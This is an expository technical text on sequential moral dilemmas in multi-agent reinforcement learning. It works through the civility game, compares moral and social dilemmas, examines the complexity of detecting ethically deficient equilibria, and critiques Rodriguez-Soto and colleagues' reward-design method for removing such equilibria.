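Some of the usual remedies for social dilemmas would not work either. Two agents who each cared about the other's return as much as their own would still be unethical, because each unethical choice adds 0.15 to their combined return. Retaliation would fail because each agent can secure at least 5.45 by being unethical, so no threat confined to these two policies could make it accept an arrangement worth 5.30. A binding contract would not help, because the two walkers would agree to keep throwing litter.

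All of this depends on the figure of 3 for getting hurt. If the victim's loss grew in proportion to that figure and nothing else changed, raising the figure from 3 to 4 would raise the loss from 0.93 to 1.24, and two unethical agents would each get 5.30 + 1.08 − 1.24 = 5.14. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, even though the norm and the scores would be the same.

Raising the injury penalty above 3 would not address every moral concern, because neither agent's reward includes anything for a clean street and other people who use the street do not appear in the game. For injuries alone, a properly set penalty may create a social dilemma and make a separate moral value unnecessary. But that argument assumes that throwing litter at someone is wrong only if it harms the victim more than it benefits the thrower, and many people would deny that.

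### Moral dilemmas and social dilemmas

*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of psychological research, defines a social dilemma by two properties: each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, and everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. If civility counts as cooperation, the civility game has the first property but not the second. It also fails the first and third inequalities that Leibo and colleagues use. It fails the third because twice the reward for mutual cooperation is 10.60, less than the 10.75 that an exploiter and a victim earn together.

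Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues left the formal relationship between moral and social dilemmas for future work. Small examples show that a game can be a moral dilemma without being a social dilemma, and vice versa.

| | Social dilemma | No social dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemma** | Two factories dump waste in a lake they share | The public civility game |
| **No moral dilemma** | Two shops undercut each other's prices | The civility game with a deposit on the litter |

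The factories have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each saves money by dumping in the lake, but both would be better off if neither did. If a norm forbids dumping, the equilibrium in which both dump is deficient by Kollock's standard and by the moral one. Pollution is one of Dawes's examples of a social dilemma. The two ideas are easy to confuse here because people condemn the same conduct that hurts everyone.

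The shops can have the same payoffs. Both would earn more if both kept their prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other, so both charge low prices. Suppose a norm forbids keeping prices high, as collusion, and nothing else in the game deserves praise or blame. The only equilibrium is then ethically aligned. Cooperation between the shops would mean keeping prices high, so a designer who taught their pricing software to escape the social dilemma would be teaching it to collude.

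The game is neither if the litter is a bottle with a deposit and the refund adds 2 to an ethical agent's return. Against an ethical agent, being ethical then gives 7.30 and being unethical gives 6.38. Against an unethical agent, they give 6.37 and 5.45. The ethical policy now dominates the unethical one, and both agents are best off when both follow it.

A change of norms can move a game from one row of the table to the other without changing any payoff. If no norm protected the lake and nobody praised restraint, the factories would still face a social dilemma, but they would no longer face a moral one because every policy would be ethically aligned.

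### Forced choices between wrongs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, philosophers use the term "moral dilemma" for a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two or more acts and can do each, but cannot do them all. In a genuine dilemma, neither requirement overrides the other, so the agent does something wrong whatever happens. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, for example, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells a mother that she must choose which of her two children will die, and that both will die if she refuses.

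The 2020 definition excludes cases like this. If every available act in some state breaks a norm, no policy complies with the norms, so the game is not ethically attainable and cannot be a sequential moral dilemma. Under the 2022 revision, Sophie does have an ethical policy. Choosing either child keeps the violation as small as possible, provided that the two children count equally and refusing carries the heavier penalty.

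This matches the view of some philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist and hold that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other. Defenders of dilemmas reply that she would rightly feel guilty whichever child she saved, and that guilt is appropriate only if she has done wrong. Their opponents think she should instead feel regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. The formalism cannot settle that dispute, although the penalty remains in $V^i_N$ after Sophie has done the best she can.

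McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, gives a version with several agents. Sally and Frank have each promised their daughter a particular doll for her birthday tomorrow, and the only shop in town that sells the dolls has one left. Either parent can keep the promise, but not both. If a norm obliges each parent to deliver the doll, no joint policy complies, so the game is not ethically attainable. Attainability has to concern joint policies because whether one parent can keep the promise depends on what the other does.

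Sally and Frank are willing to do right but cannot both succeed, whereas the two walkers could both succeed but would lose by trying. McConnell adds that conflicts like Sally and Frank's can arise under act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no alternative has better consequences, although philosophers often praise it for ruling out dilemmas within a single person. So even when it is clear what each agent should do under a moral theory, the agents' duties can still conflict.

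Some machine learning research also uses "moral dilemma" in the philosophers' sense. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 test problems in the style of the trolley dilemma, where an agent must choose who is harmed. It ranks the norms in each problem by priority and scores the agent's moral conduct separately from its success at the task. Existing methods for training agents under safety constraints showed serious limitations on these problems.

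A ranking gives a designer something definite to test, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties with ranking moral principles. First, preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not when the harm is slight and the promise is important. Second, a ranking doesn't help Sophie, who can save only one of her two children, because the same principle, that she should save her child, applies to both.

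### A logic of ethical dilemmas

Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, formalize the forced choice in a logic. In their simplest example, an agent faces a dilemma because it can only go left, which kills Alice, or right, which kills Bob. If the agent can also leave it to chance which of the two dies, there is no dilemma even though one of them still dies, because the agent no longer has to choose a victim knowingly.

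They write $[C : \varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_n]$ for the claim that a coalition of agents $C$, which may have a single member, faces a dilemma between the statements $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_n$. The claim is true under two conditions:

1. Whatever the coalition does, its choice guarantees that some particular statement on the list comes true, regardless of chance and of what everybody else does.
2. No shorter list made from the same statements has this property.

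Leaving the outcome to chance guarantees that Alice or Bob dies, but does not guarantee the death of either one in particular, so the list "Alice dies, Bob dies" fails the first condition. The second condition keeps irrelevant alternatives off the list. An agent must also be able to tell which action kills whom to face a dilemma in this sense.

Naumov and Yew prove that dilemmas cannot be reduced to blame, where an agent is to blame for an outcome that it had the power to prevent. When Alice dies, the agent is to blame whether or not it could have left the outcome to chance, because going right would have saved her. Blame is therefore the same in both situations, but only one of them is a dilemma.

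In the main example, two self-driving cars are heading for four pedestrians on a highway, too late to stop. If both cars go straight or both pull left, the pedestrians die. If one goes straight and the other pulls left, the cars collide. Either car can instead pull right into a bus, which kills its own passengers and some of those on the bus. A car that decides alone can choose to hit a bus, but if it goes straight or pulls left, the other car's move determines which disaster follows. If the cars decide together, they can choose among four definite outcomes: hitting the pedestrians, colliding with each other, hitting one bus, or hitting the other.

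The logic can also limit the sacrifice that each agent will accept. Each action's sacrifice is measured relative to the available action that sacrifices the least. If a car's four options are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the sacrifices are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and a limit of zero leaves only the two options that kill five. A manufacturer could instead count only deaths inside its own vehicle, as a manager at Mercedes-Benz once suggested before the company withdrew the idea.

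These games have costs but no returns or equilibria, so the logic describes what agents must choose between but not where self-interested agents will settle. It also doesn't specify which statements are bad. Suppose a walker can either throw the litter and certainly hit somebody, or wait and arrive late. The walker faces a dilemma between "somebody gets hurt" and "I am late", although only the first is morally wrong. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' concept concerns exactly this kind of choice, in which the signature already defines what is right but the agent would get a higher return by doing otherwise.

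The limit on sacrifice can make a self-interested choice look necessary. Suppose that the sacrifice is the time an action takes and that the walker will accept no delay. Waiting is then ruled out, and the only statement left on the list is that somebody gets hurt. The injury looks unavoidable only because the walker refuses to be late.

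## Detecting an ethically deficient equilibrium

The definition of a sequential moral dilemma does not include a method for recognising one. To turn it into a test, a designer can ask three questions about a game:

1. Does an ethically aligned joint policy exist?
2. Is any aligned joint policy stable, so that no agent would gain by abandoning it alone?
3. Does the game have an equilibrium that is not aligned?

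A game is a dilemma if the answers to the first and third questions are yes. Stability affects the choice of remedy but is not part of the definition. If good conduct is stable, helping the agents coordinate on it may be enough. Otherwise, self-interested agents have a reason to abandon it even after everyone has adopted it.

### Two boats and a treatment plant

Suppose two fishing boats have to get rid of oily water. A treatment plant in the harbour charges a flat fee of 3, which the boats split if both use it. Dumping the water at sea is free but harms the fish. Each boat's catch is worth 5.5 if neither dumps, 3 if one does and 1 if both do. A norm forbids dumping, and nothing in the game earns praise. The table gives one boat's payoffs, which match those of the Stag Hunt in the paper by Leibo and colleagues.

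| | Other boat uses the plant | Other boat dumps |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Uses the plant** | 4 | 0 |
| **Dumps** | 3 | 1 |

As with the two neighbours and their sofas, the aligned joint policy and mutual dumping are both equilibria. A boat that switched alone would drop from 4 to 3 under the aligned policy and from 1 to 0 under mutual dumping. In a third equilibrium, each boat dumps half the time and earns 2 on average. This equilibrium is also deficient, but agents are unlikely to stay in it, because any change in how often one boat dumps gives the other a reason to always dump or never dump.

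The unethical policy dominates the ethical one in the civility game, but the ethical policy dominates in the version with a deposit on the litter, so the answers below differ between the two versions. They consider only these two policies.

| | Two boats | Civility game | Civility game with a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An aligned joint policy exists** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **An aligned joint policy is stable** | Yes | No | Yes |
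| **A deficient equilibrium exists** | Yes | Yes | No |

A designer who checked only whether good conduct was stable would wrongly conclude that the boats had no deficient equilibrium. If no aligned joint policy is stable, however, a deficient equilibrium must exist, because every finite Markov game has at least one equilibrium.

### Exact answers in tiny games

The designer can easily check norm compliance by removing, in each state, every action that a norm forbids and every alternative to an action that a norm requires. If this leaves any state with no actions, the game is not ethically attainable.

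Praise is harder, because the most an agent can earn may depend on what the others do. An aligned joint policy has to be an equilibrium of a second game in which agents have only the remaining actions and praise is the only reward. If agents cannot affect each other's opportunities for praise, this second game splits into a separate Markov decision process for each agent, which standard methods solve quickly.

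A designer can look for equilibria of the original game by listing all the deterministic joint policies and checking each one. To check a joint policy, the designer computes the best return each agent could get with the other agents' policies fixed, and compares it with the agent's current return. Each check takes little computation, but the list can be very long. With six actions, as in the civility game, and only ten states, each agent has about 60 million deterministic policies, and two agents have 3.7 quadrillion pairs. The list also omits equilibria in which agents randomise.

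A designer can sometimes prove, without listing the equilibria, that none is deficient. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that every equilibrium is aligned if an unethical policy is never a best response, whatever the other agents do. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an unethical policy might be a best response only to behaviour that never occurs in equilibrium.

### How hard the general problem is

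Even finding one equilibrium is hard in general. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that for two players the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. "Complete" means that an efficient method for this problem would give one for every problem in the class. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves the same result for discounted Markov games. According to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025), even an approximate equilibrium is hard to find, including in two-player games where only one player moves at a time.

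An auditor must find an equilibrium with a certain property, which is harder than finding any equilibrium. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which a given player ever takes a given action. It is also NP-hard to decide whether the game has an equilibrium in which the player never takes that action. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve all its cases.

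Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. The formula has $n$ variables and a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", and at least one part of each clause must hold. Both players have a fallback action $f$, and mutual fallback is an equilibrium that pays 0 to each. Alternatively, each can choose at random among $n$ statements, one per variable, that together make every variable true or false. If both use the same statements, each gets 1. A player can also challenge a clause, which pays 2 if the other player's statement is not part of the clause and $2-n$ if it is. If the statements satisfy the clause, at least one of them is part of it, so a challenge pays on average at most

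$$\frac{1}{n}(2-n) + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot 2 = 1,$$

and nobody gains by making it. If the statements do not satisfy the clause, the challenge always pays 2, and the players are not in equilibrium. The game therefore has an equilibrium besides mutual fallback exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding that is a classic NP-hard problem.

The same construction shows that recognising a sequential moral dilemma is NP-hard, even with two players and one state. Suppose norms forbid every action except $f$ and nothing earns praise. Both players can always choose $f$, so an aligned joint policy exists, and the game is therefore a sequential moral dilemma exactly when the formula has a solution. If a norm instead forbids only $f$, it is NP-hard to decide whether any aligned joint policy is stable.

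Other versions of the problem can be harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that deciding whether a Markov game has an equilibrium without randomisation is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. With three or more players, some questions about equilibria are as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves this for the question of whether some equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would make anyone better off without making someone worse off.

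*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) concludes from results of this kind across several moral theories that perfect moral machines are impossible. But hardness results concern the worst case, and a designer may not need a method that works for every game. The civility game is easy to solve because one policy dominates the other, and linear programming quickly solves any two-player zero-sum game.

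### Payoff tables from trained policies

For large games, researchers usually choose or train a few policies, simulate combinations of them, average the payoffs into a table and look for equilibria in it. Leibo and colleagues built such a table from their cooperators and defectors in Gathering and Wolfpack. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys the method, which has been used for over twenty years to study auctions, financial markets and cyber-security. For a moral audit, the analyst would also record which policies break norms.

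The number of policy combinations grows quickly. Ten agents with five policies each have about 9.8 million, though only 1,001 are distinct if the agents are interchangeable. Checking whether one combination is a Nash equilibrium takes much less computation, because only one agent deviates at a time. If each agent follows a single policy without randomising among the five, there are 40 deviations to simulate.

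Since the payoffs are averages over a limited number of runs, the table can contain equilibria that the real game lacks. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and found many such false equilibria after 100 simulations per combination, but steadily fewer as they increased the number to 1,000. They also give a standard bound on the simulations needed. To estimate $k$ payoffs to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ that any estimate is further off, the analyst needs

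$$m \geq \frac{c^2 \ln(2k/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

simulations per combination, where $c$ is the range of possible payoffs. Suppose an auditor wants to detect the civility game's advantage of 1.08 for the unethical policy. The estimates then have to be within about 0.5. With a payoff range of 20, eight payoffs and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4,600 episodes per combination. True equilibria can also look slightly unstable. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, an agent may appear to gain up to $2\epsilon$ by leaving a true equilibrium, so an auditor should not discard near misses.

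Running more simulations cannot make up for leaving out a policy. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four policies in which an analyst adds them to the payoff table one at a time and finds an apparent equilibrium at every stage. An agent free to use any of the four could gain 3 by deviating from the first apparent equilibrium, 4 from the second and 5 from the third. The analyst finds the true equilibrium only after adding the last policy. In an audit, the missing policy might be one that breaks the norm and that nobody thought to train.

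Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) generate the missing policies automatically. In the simplest version, the analyst finds an equilibrium of the current table, trains a best response to it for each agent, adds these policies to the table and repeats. If the best responses are exact and already in the table, the equilibrium holds in the full game. Wellman and colleagues report that training the new policies on a different objective can steer the search towards equilibria with particular qualities. An auditor could therefore look for deficient equilibria by rewarding norm violations while training new policies, then testing the resulting equilibria with the original rewards.

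Garrido-Merchán recommends an empirical payoff table for a pair of language-model agents that negotiate a contract, with strategies defined by their prompts. Average returns would not show whether either agent could do better with a different strategy. Policies missing from the table are an especially serious problem here, because the range of possible prompts is so open that no one has characterised it.

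### Schelling diagrams

When many interchangeable agents choose between two policies, a Schelling diagram is easier to read than a table. It plots the average payoffs for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. In the boats game, as the number of other cooperators rises from zero to one, the cooperator's payoff rises from 0 to 4 and the defector's from 1 to 3. The curves cross, so each boat does best by doing what the other does. In the civility game, the curve for unethical agents is 1.08 higher at both points, so the curves do not cross.

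Willis and colleagues drew these diagrams in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* for three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that never regrow once the last apple is gone. Defecting always earned an agent more reward, however many others cooperated. In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. One agent cannot reduce the pollution alone, so the group's total reward jumped when a second agent cooperated.

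A Schelling diagram shows only the two chosen policies, so its two curves cannot represent a three-way choice, such as throwing the litter, pushing it aside or taking it to a wastebasket. For a moral audit, the cooperators have to be agents whose policies are aligned, because cooperation is not the same as alignment.

### Testing a group with a best response

To test whether an aligned joint policy is stable, a designer can train one agent on its own reward while keeping the other agents' policies fixed. Since the others don't change, the usual guarantees for single-agent learning apply. The agent's gain is its return after training minus its return from the aligned policy. Garrido-Merchán recommends a measure called NashConv, which is the sum of all the agents' possible gains and is zero at an equilibrium. NashConv is 1.08 + 1.08 = 2.16 when both walkers are ethical and zero when both boats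 use the plant.

If the trained agent gains by deviating, and the gain is too large to be sampling error, the aligned joint policy is not an equilibrium. If it does not gain, that is weaker evidence that the policy is an equilibrium, because the agent may have failed to learn a profitable deviation. The designer also has to test every starting state, since a gain available in only a few may not show up in the average.

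Designers can use the same test to check a suspected deficient equilibrium, but then a poor learner can cause a false alarm. Suppose every agent breaks a norm and the trained agent finds no strategy that earns more reward. The group may be in a deficient equilibrium, or the agent may have failed to discover that following the norm earns more. In small games, designers can avoid this uncertainty by computing the best response exactly.

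### Training on self-interest alone

Designers can also train each agent on its own rewards and then score the agents' behaviour against the norms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did this with the original civility game, repeating the training and testing 300 times. After training, an agent got hurt in 63% of episodes, and the litter ended up in a wastebasket in only 13%.

They concluded that the agents had reached an equilibrium because their rewards levelled off at the highest possible values. A flat reward curve alone would not justify this conclusion. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation of learning in rock-paper-scissors, the average payoff stayed at zero while the policy kept cycling through different mixtures of the three moves. The civility result is more convincing because the agents' total reward per episode settled at about 15, close to the 17 they could earn with no litter in the way.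 A best-response test would still be a more direct check for equilibrium.

Bad behaviour after training does not prove that the incentives favour it. In Externality Mushrooms, the third game that Willis and colleagues studied, green mushrooms give a reward that all five agents share, and red ones reward only the eater. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so agents eventually do better for themselves by eating green ones. But this benefit is so delayed that agents trained directly in the five-player game ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that began training alone, with others added one at a time, learned to eat more green ones. The selfish outcome was therefore not an equilibrium, because an agent could have gained by switching to green mushrooms.

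### Why a failed search proves little

A game can have an ethically deficient equilibrium even when the trained agents behave well, because learning finds only some equilibria. Suppose each boat gradually shifts towards whichever option has been giving it the higher reward. If both start out using the plant more than half the time, they end up always using it, but if both start below half, they end up always dumping. A designer who starts every run with boats that mostly use the plant could therefore miss the deficient equilibrium, however many times they repeat the experiment.

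Random starting points help find deficient equilibria, but rare ones are easy to miss. If 1% of starting points lead to a deficient equilibrium, 100 independent runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 runs still have a 5% chance. No learning procedure is sure to reach even one Nash equilibrium in every game, let alone every equilibrium.

Small changes in payoffs can also alter which equilibrium learners reach. If a boat that dumps alone gets 3.5 instead of 3, both equilibria remain, but using the plant is now the better choice only if the other boat uses it more than two thirds of the time. Mutual dumping is then the less risky equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners with some randomness in their choices tend to settle on the less risky equilibrium, even if another gives everyone a higher payoff.

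A test with fewer agents than the final system could miss an ethically deficient equilibrium. When Willis and colleagues trained two to four agents in Commons Harvest, the apples lasted in all five training runs. With five or more agents, the group's reward collapsed because each agent bore a smaller share of the harm from overharvesting.

### How much self-interest a game tolerates

Willis and colleagues also measured how self-interested agents can be before cooperation fails. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so its new reward is

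$$R'_i = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which every agent prefers to cooperate. It ranges from 1, where agents cooperate without sharing rewards, down to $1/n$, where each agent cares equally about everyone's reward. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 from cooperating and $4s$ from defecting. Against a defector, the player gets $4(1-s)$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if $s$ is below 0.75.

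In larger games, the researchers had to estimate the level by experiment. They first trained agents on their own rewards, so that they began with selfish habits, and then reduced $s$ in steps until the group's total reward stopped improving significantly. In Commons Harvest, the total averaged 295 at $s = 0.33$ and 540 at $s = 0.29$, so they put the level between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29, each agent's own reward still counts about two and a half times as much as any other agent's. For Clean Up, they estimated a level between 0.25 and 0.29. These estimates come from five training runs per game, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training or more runs might change them slightly.

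When training began with agents that had only played alone, groups learned to cooperate at slightly higher values of $s$, though more slowly. The published levels are therefore conservative, since they are low enough for agents to abandon selfish habits they have already learned.

Good conduct can be stable even when the level is low. For the boats, $s$ must be below two thirds for using the plant to be best whatever the other boat does, and this threshold is lower than the 0.75 in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet if both boats already use the plant, neither has a reason to stop, even if both are completely selfish. Two selfish cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma would each have a reason to defect.

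The measure also assumes that cooperation raises the group's total reward, but ethical conduct in the civility game does not. An ethical walker facing another ethical walker gets 5.30. If each walker weights its own return by $s$ and the other's by $1-s$, switching to the unethical policy would give $6.38s + 4.37(1-s)$, which is less than 5.30 only if $s$ is below 0.46. With two agents, the lowest value on the scale is 0.5, so the civility game has no self-interest level. The walkers would have to weight each other's returns more heavily than their own before sharing rewards could make them civil.

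## Changing the rewards so that no deficient equilibrium remains

A designer who finds a deficient equilibrium can try to remove it by changing the agents' rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep the game's actions and transitions the same and add the moral reward to each agent's own reward. The designer then only has to choose penalties and scores large enough that every equilibrium of the new game is aligned.

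Some added rewards cannot remove a deficient equilibrium. Engineers often add rewards only to speed up learning, and a common method gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ whenever play moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over any course of play these additions come to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so they favour no policy over another. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) reports that Ng et al. proved that this method preserves a single agent's best policies, and that later work extended the result to Nash equilibria. The method may therefore help agents find an equilibrium, but it cannot remove a deficient one.

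### From best responses to one inequality

Suppose that whenever an agent's policy is unaligned, the agent could get a strictly higher return in at least one state by switching to some aligned policy while the others' policies stay fixed. Then no joint policy with an unaligned agent can be an equilibrium, because an equilibrium requires best responses in every state. The theorem behind the structural solution applies this lemma to the game with the moral reward added. If the condition holds there, the new game is not a sequential moral dilemma. Every finite Markov game has an equilibrium, so the new game has at least one, and all of its equilibria must be aligned.

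Checking the condition for every joint policy would take far too long, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replace it with one comparison per agent at the starting state:

$$\min_{\pi^{-i}} V^i_{(BR^i_v(\pi^{-i}),\,\pi^{-i})}(s_0) \;>\; \max_{\rho\,:\,\rho^i \text{ unaligned}} V^i_{\rho}(s_0)$$

Here $BR^i_v(\pi^{-i})$ is the aligned policy that gives agent $i$ the highest return against the others' policies $\pi^{-i}$. The left side is the return of an aligned agent when the others behave in the worst way for it. The right side is the highest return an unaligned agent could get if the others behaved in the best way for it.

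In any joint policy where agent $i$ is unaligned, the agent's return is at most the right side of the inequality, and its best aligned response to the same opponents would earn at least the left side. If the left side is larger, the agent gains by switching to that response, so the joint policy is not an equilibrium.

### How much reward the civility game needs

In the civility game, an ethical walker gets least, 4.37, when the other walker is unethical, and an unethical walker gets most, 6.38, when the other is ethical. The moral reward must make up this difference of 2.01 to satisfy the inequality.

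The temptation to be unethical is much smaller, at 1.08 whatever the other walker does. Suppose the moral reward adds 1.5 to the ethical policy's return and nothing to the unethical policy's return. L's returns are then as follows.

| | R is ethical | R is unethical |
|---|---:|---:|
| **L is ethical** | 6.80 | 5.87 |
| **L is unethical** | 6.38 | 5.45 |

The ethical policy is now dominant, so the only equilibrium is for both walkers to be ethical. But the inequality fails, because 5.87 is less than 6.38. The inequality compares an ethical walker with an unethical neighbour to an unethical walker with an ethical neighbour, and no walker chooses between those two situations. The extra 0.93 in the gap is the harm that an unethical neighbour does, which doesn't affect either walker's incentive to be unethical.

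Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose a penalty and a praise of 10 to ensure the inequality held, and note that other values would also work. The praise is worth less than 10 at the start of an episode, because it is delayed and comes only when the litter is in the agent's way. If it came on the second tick on half of all days, it would add 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 3.5 to the average return, which would still be enough.

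The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe it as both. Their proof establishes only sufficiency, and the two fishing boats provide a counterexample to necessity. Suppose the harbour pays one boat 1.5 whenever it uses the treatment plant. That boat now gets 5.5 instead of 3 by using the plant if the other does too, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other dumps, so it always uses the plant. The second boat then does best by using it too. The only equilibrium is aligned, even though dumping is still the second boat's best response to a boat that dumps.

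### Policies that are almost aligned

If agents may randomise, the inequality can never hold in the civility game. Suppose the moral reward adds 3 to the ethical policy's return. An ethical walker then gets 7.37 in the worst case, which is above 6.38. But a walker who is ethical on 99 days out of 100 and unethical on the other is unaligned, and against an ethical neighbour this policy earns 0.99 × 8.30 + 0.01 × 6.38 = 8.28, which is more than 7.37. A larger moral reward does not help, because for any reward, a rare enough lapse has the same effect.

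The designer can fix this by considering only deterministic policies on the right side, while still allowing the other agents to randomise. The guarantee remains valid because, when the others' policies are fixed, a random policy is a best response only if every action it uses is optimal. So if an unaligned random policy were a best response, some unaligned deterministic policy would be one too.

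A related problem arises from checking only the starting state, because alignment concerns every state, including those that play never reaches. If the litter starts in R's path and R takes it to the wastebasket, L never has to deal with it. L then earns the same whether or not it would have thrown the litter at somebody, so the inequality fails for that starting position. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest splitting a game with several starting states into separate games, but in their example they compare returns averaged over all six positions. To apply the inequality to each starting position separately, a designer would have to disregard misconduct in situations that do not arise.

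### A dilemma that the inequality misses

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that suitable penalties and praise can solve any sequential moral dilemma. But their proof shows only that a dilemma is solved if the inequality holds, and in some games no combination of penalties and praise satisfies it.

Suppose two pieces of litter lie in a street. One walker arrives early and either clears both or leaves them. A second walker arrives later and can pick up 0, 1 or 2 pieces if they are still there. Picking up a piece lowers a walker's own reward by 1 and earns praise $w$, and there are no norms. Without the praise, both walkers would leave the litter, although an aligned joint policy exists, so the game is a dilemma. Any $w$ above 1 solves it, because picking up each piece is then worthwhile. The first walker clears the street, and the second would do so if the first had not.

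The second walker's returns, without discounting, show why the inequality fails.

| Second walker's policy | Litter still there | Litter already cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Pick up both pieces (aligned)** | $2(w-1)$ | 0 |
| **Pick up one** | $w-1$ | 0 |
| **Pick up none** | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an aligned walker gets at most 0, because there may be nothing left to pick up. An unaligned walker can always get at least 0 by doing nothing. So no value of $w$ makes the left side of the inequality larger than the right. More praise makes the problem worse. At $w = 3$, for example, a walker who picks up one piece and leaves the other gets 2, while an aligned walker who finds a clean street gets 0.

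The theorem itself works for this game, because it allows the comparison in the state where the litter is still there. In that state, picking up both pieces is strictly better than picking up one or none. The shortcut fails because it compares returns across different behaviour by the first walker.

Calling a walker unaligned for picking up only one piece may seem odd. In *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2020 paper, Rodríguez Soto (2023) considers a similar objection about a policy that earns 95% of the available moral reward, and replies that the designer should leave any optional good acts out of the value's definition. Doing so here would not make the inequality hold, because if only the first piece earned praise, a walker who ignored it would get 0, the same as an aligned walker who found the street clean.

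### What the agents learned

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their solution by training agents in three versions of the civility game: the original, one with only the penalty for throwing litter at somebody, and one with both the penalty and the praise. The agents used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5. The researchers ran each version 300 times, with 3,000 episodes of training and 1,000 of testing per run.

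| Rewards in training | Average ticks to reach the goal | Episodes in which an agent got hurt | Litter left harmlessly at the side | Litter in a wastebasket |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Own reward only** | 3.68 | 63% | 13% | 13% |
| **Own reward and penalty** | 4.05 | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| **Own reward, penalty and praise** | 4.08 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone ended the violence. It also cut the share of episodes in which litter remained in the way from 74% in the original game to 10%. But agents trained with only the penalty had no reason to prefer the wastebasket to the side of the street, and they used each equally often. Avoiding injuries lengthened the average trip by about 10%. Adding the praise led agents to use the wastebasket every time, which added only another 0.03 ticks.

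The agents' total rewards suggest that they had reached an equilibrium. With no litter, an agent can earn at most 17 in an episode. If it has to push the litter twice to reach a wastebasket, it can earn 20 + 10 − 3 − 2 = 25. Each agent deals with the litter about half the time, so the best possible average is about 21, and the rewards levelled off at that value. An agent that already earns the maximum cannot gain by changing its policy.

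The experiment shows that ordinary learners can find the aligned equilibrium in a small game, but not how large the moral reward had to be, because the researchers report only one setting. The thesis calls these rewards hand-crafted and treats them as a first step towards computing the values automatically. Its guarantees hold only in finite environments and only for learning methods proven to find the best policy, which excludes deep reinforcement learning.

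### Rewards in training and payoffs in the world

A moral reward added during training exists only in the simulator. Outside it, a walker no longer receives 10 for using the wastebasket, and throwing the litter still gets it to its goal sooner. An agent whose policy is fixed will keep behaving as it did in training, but its owner may want it to behave differently.

Suppose each walker has an owner who cares about the original rewards and decides how to train it. An unethical agent brings its owner 1.08 more than an ethical one, whatever the other owner does. Training on moral rewards therefore solves the agents' dilemma but leaves their owners playing the original civility game, where the only equilibrium in these two policies is for both owners to leave out the moral reward.

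Rodríguez Soto argues that designing the environment, rather than the agent, protects against third-party agents whose preferences and learning methods the designer cannot control. This is true if the designer controls the rewards those agents receive, as the operator of an online marketplace might, but not if the third party can train its agent elsewhere.

Agents that keep learning after deployment face the same problem even if their owners do nothing. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planning agent to three two-player games. The planner gave the players extra rewards and punishments for 4,000 episodes. It was then switched off, and the players kept learning for another 4,000. The table shows the probability that both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

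| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Without a planner** | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| **With a planner** | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| **After switching the planner off** | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

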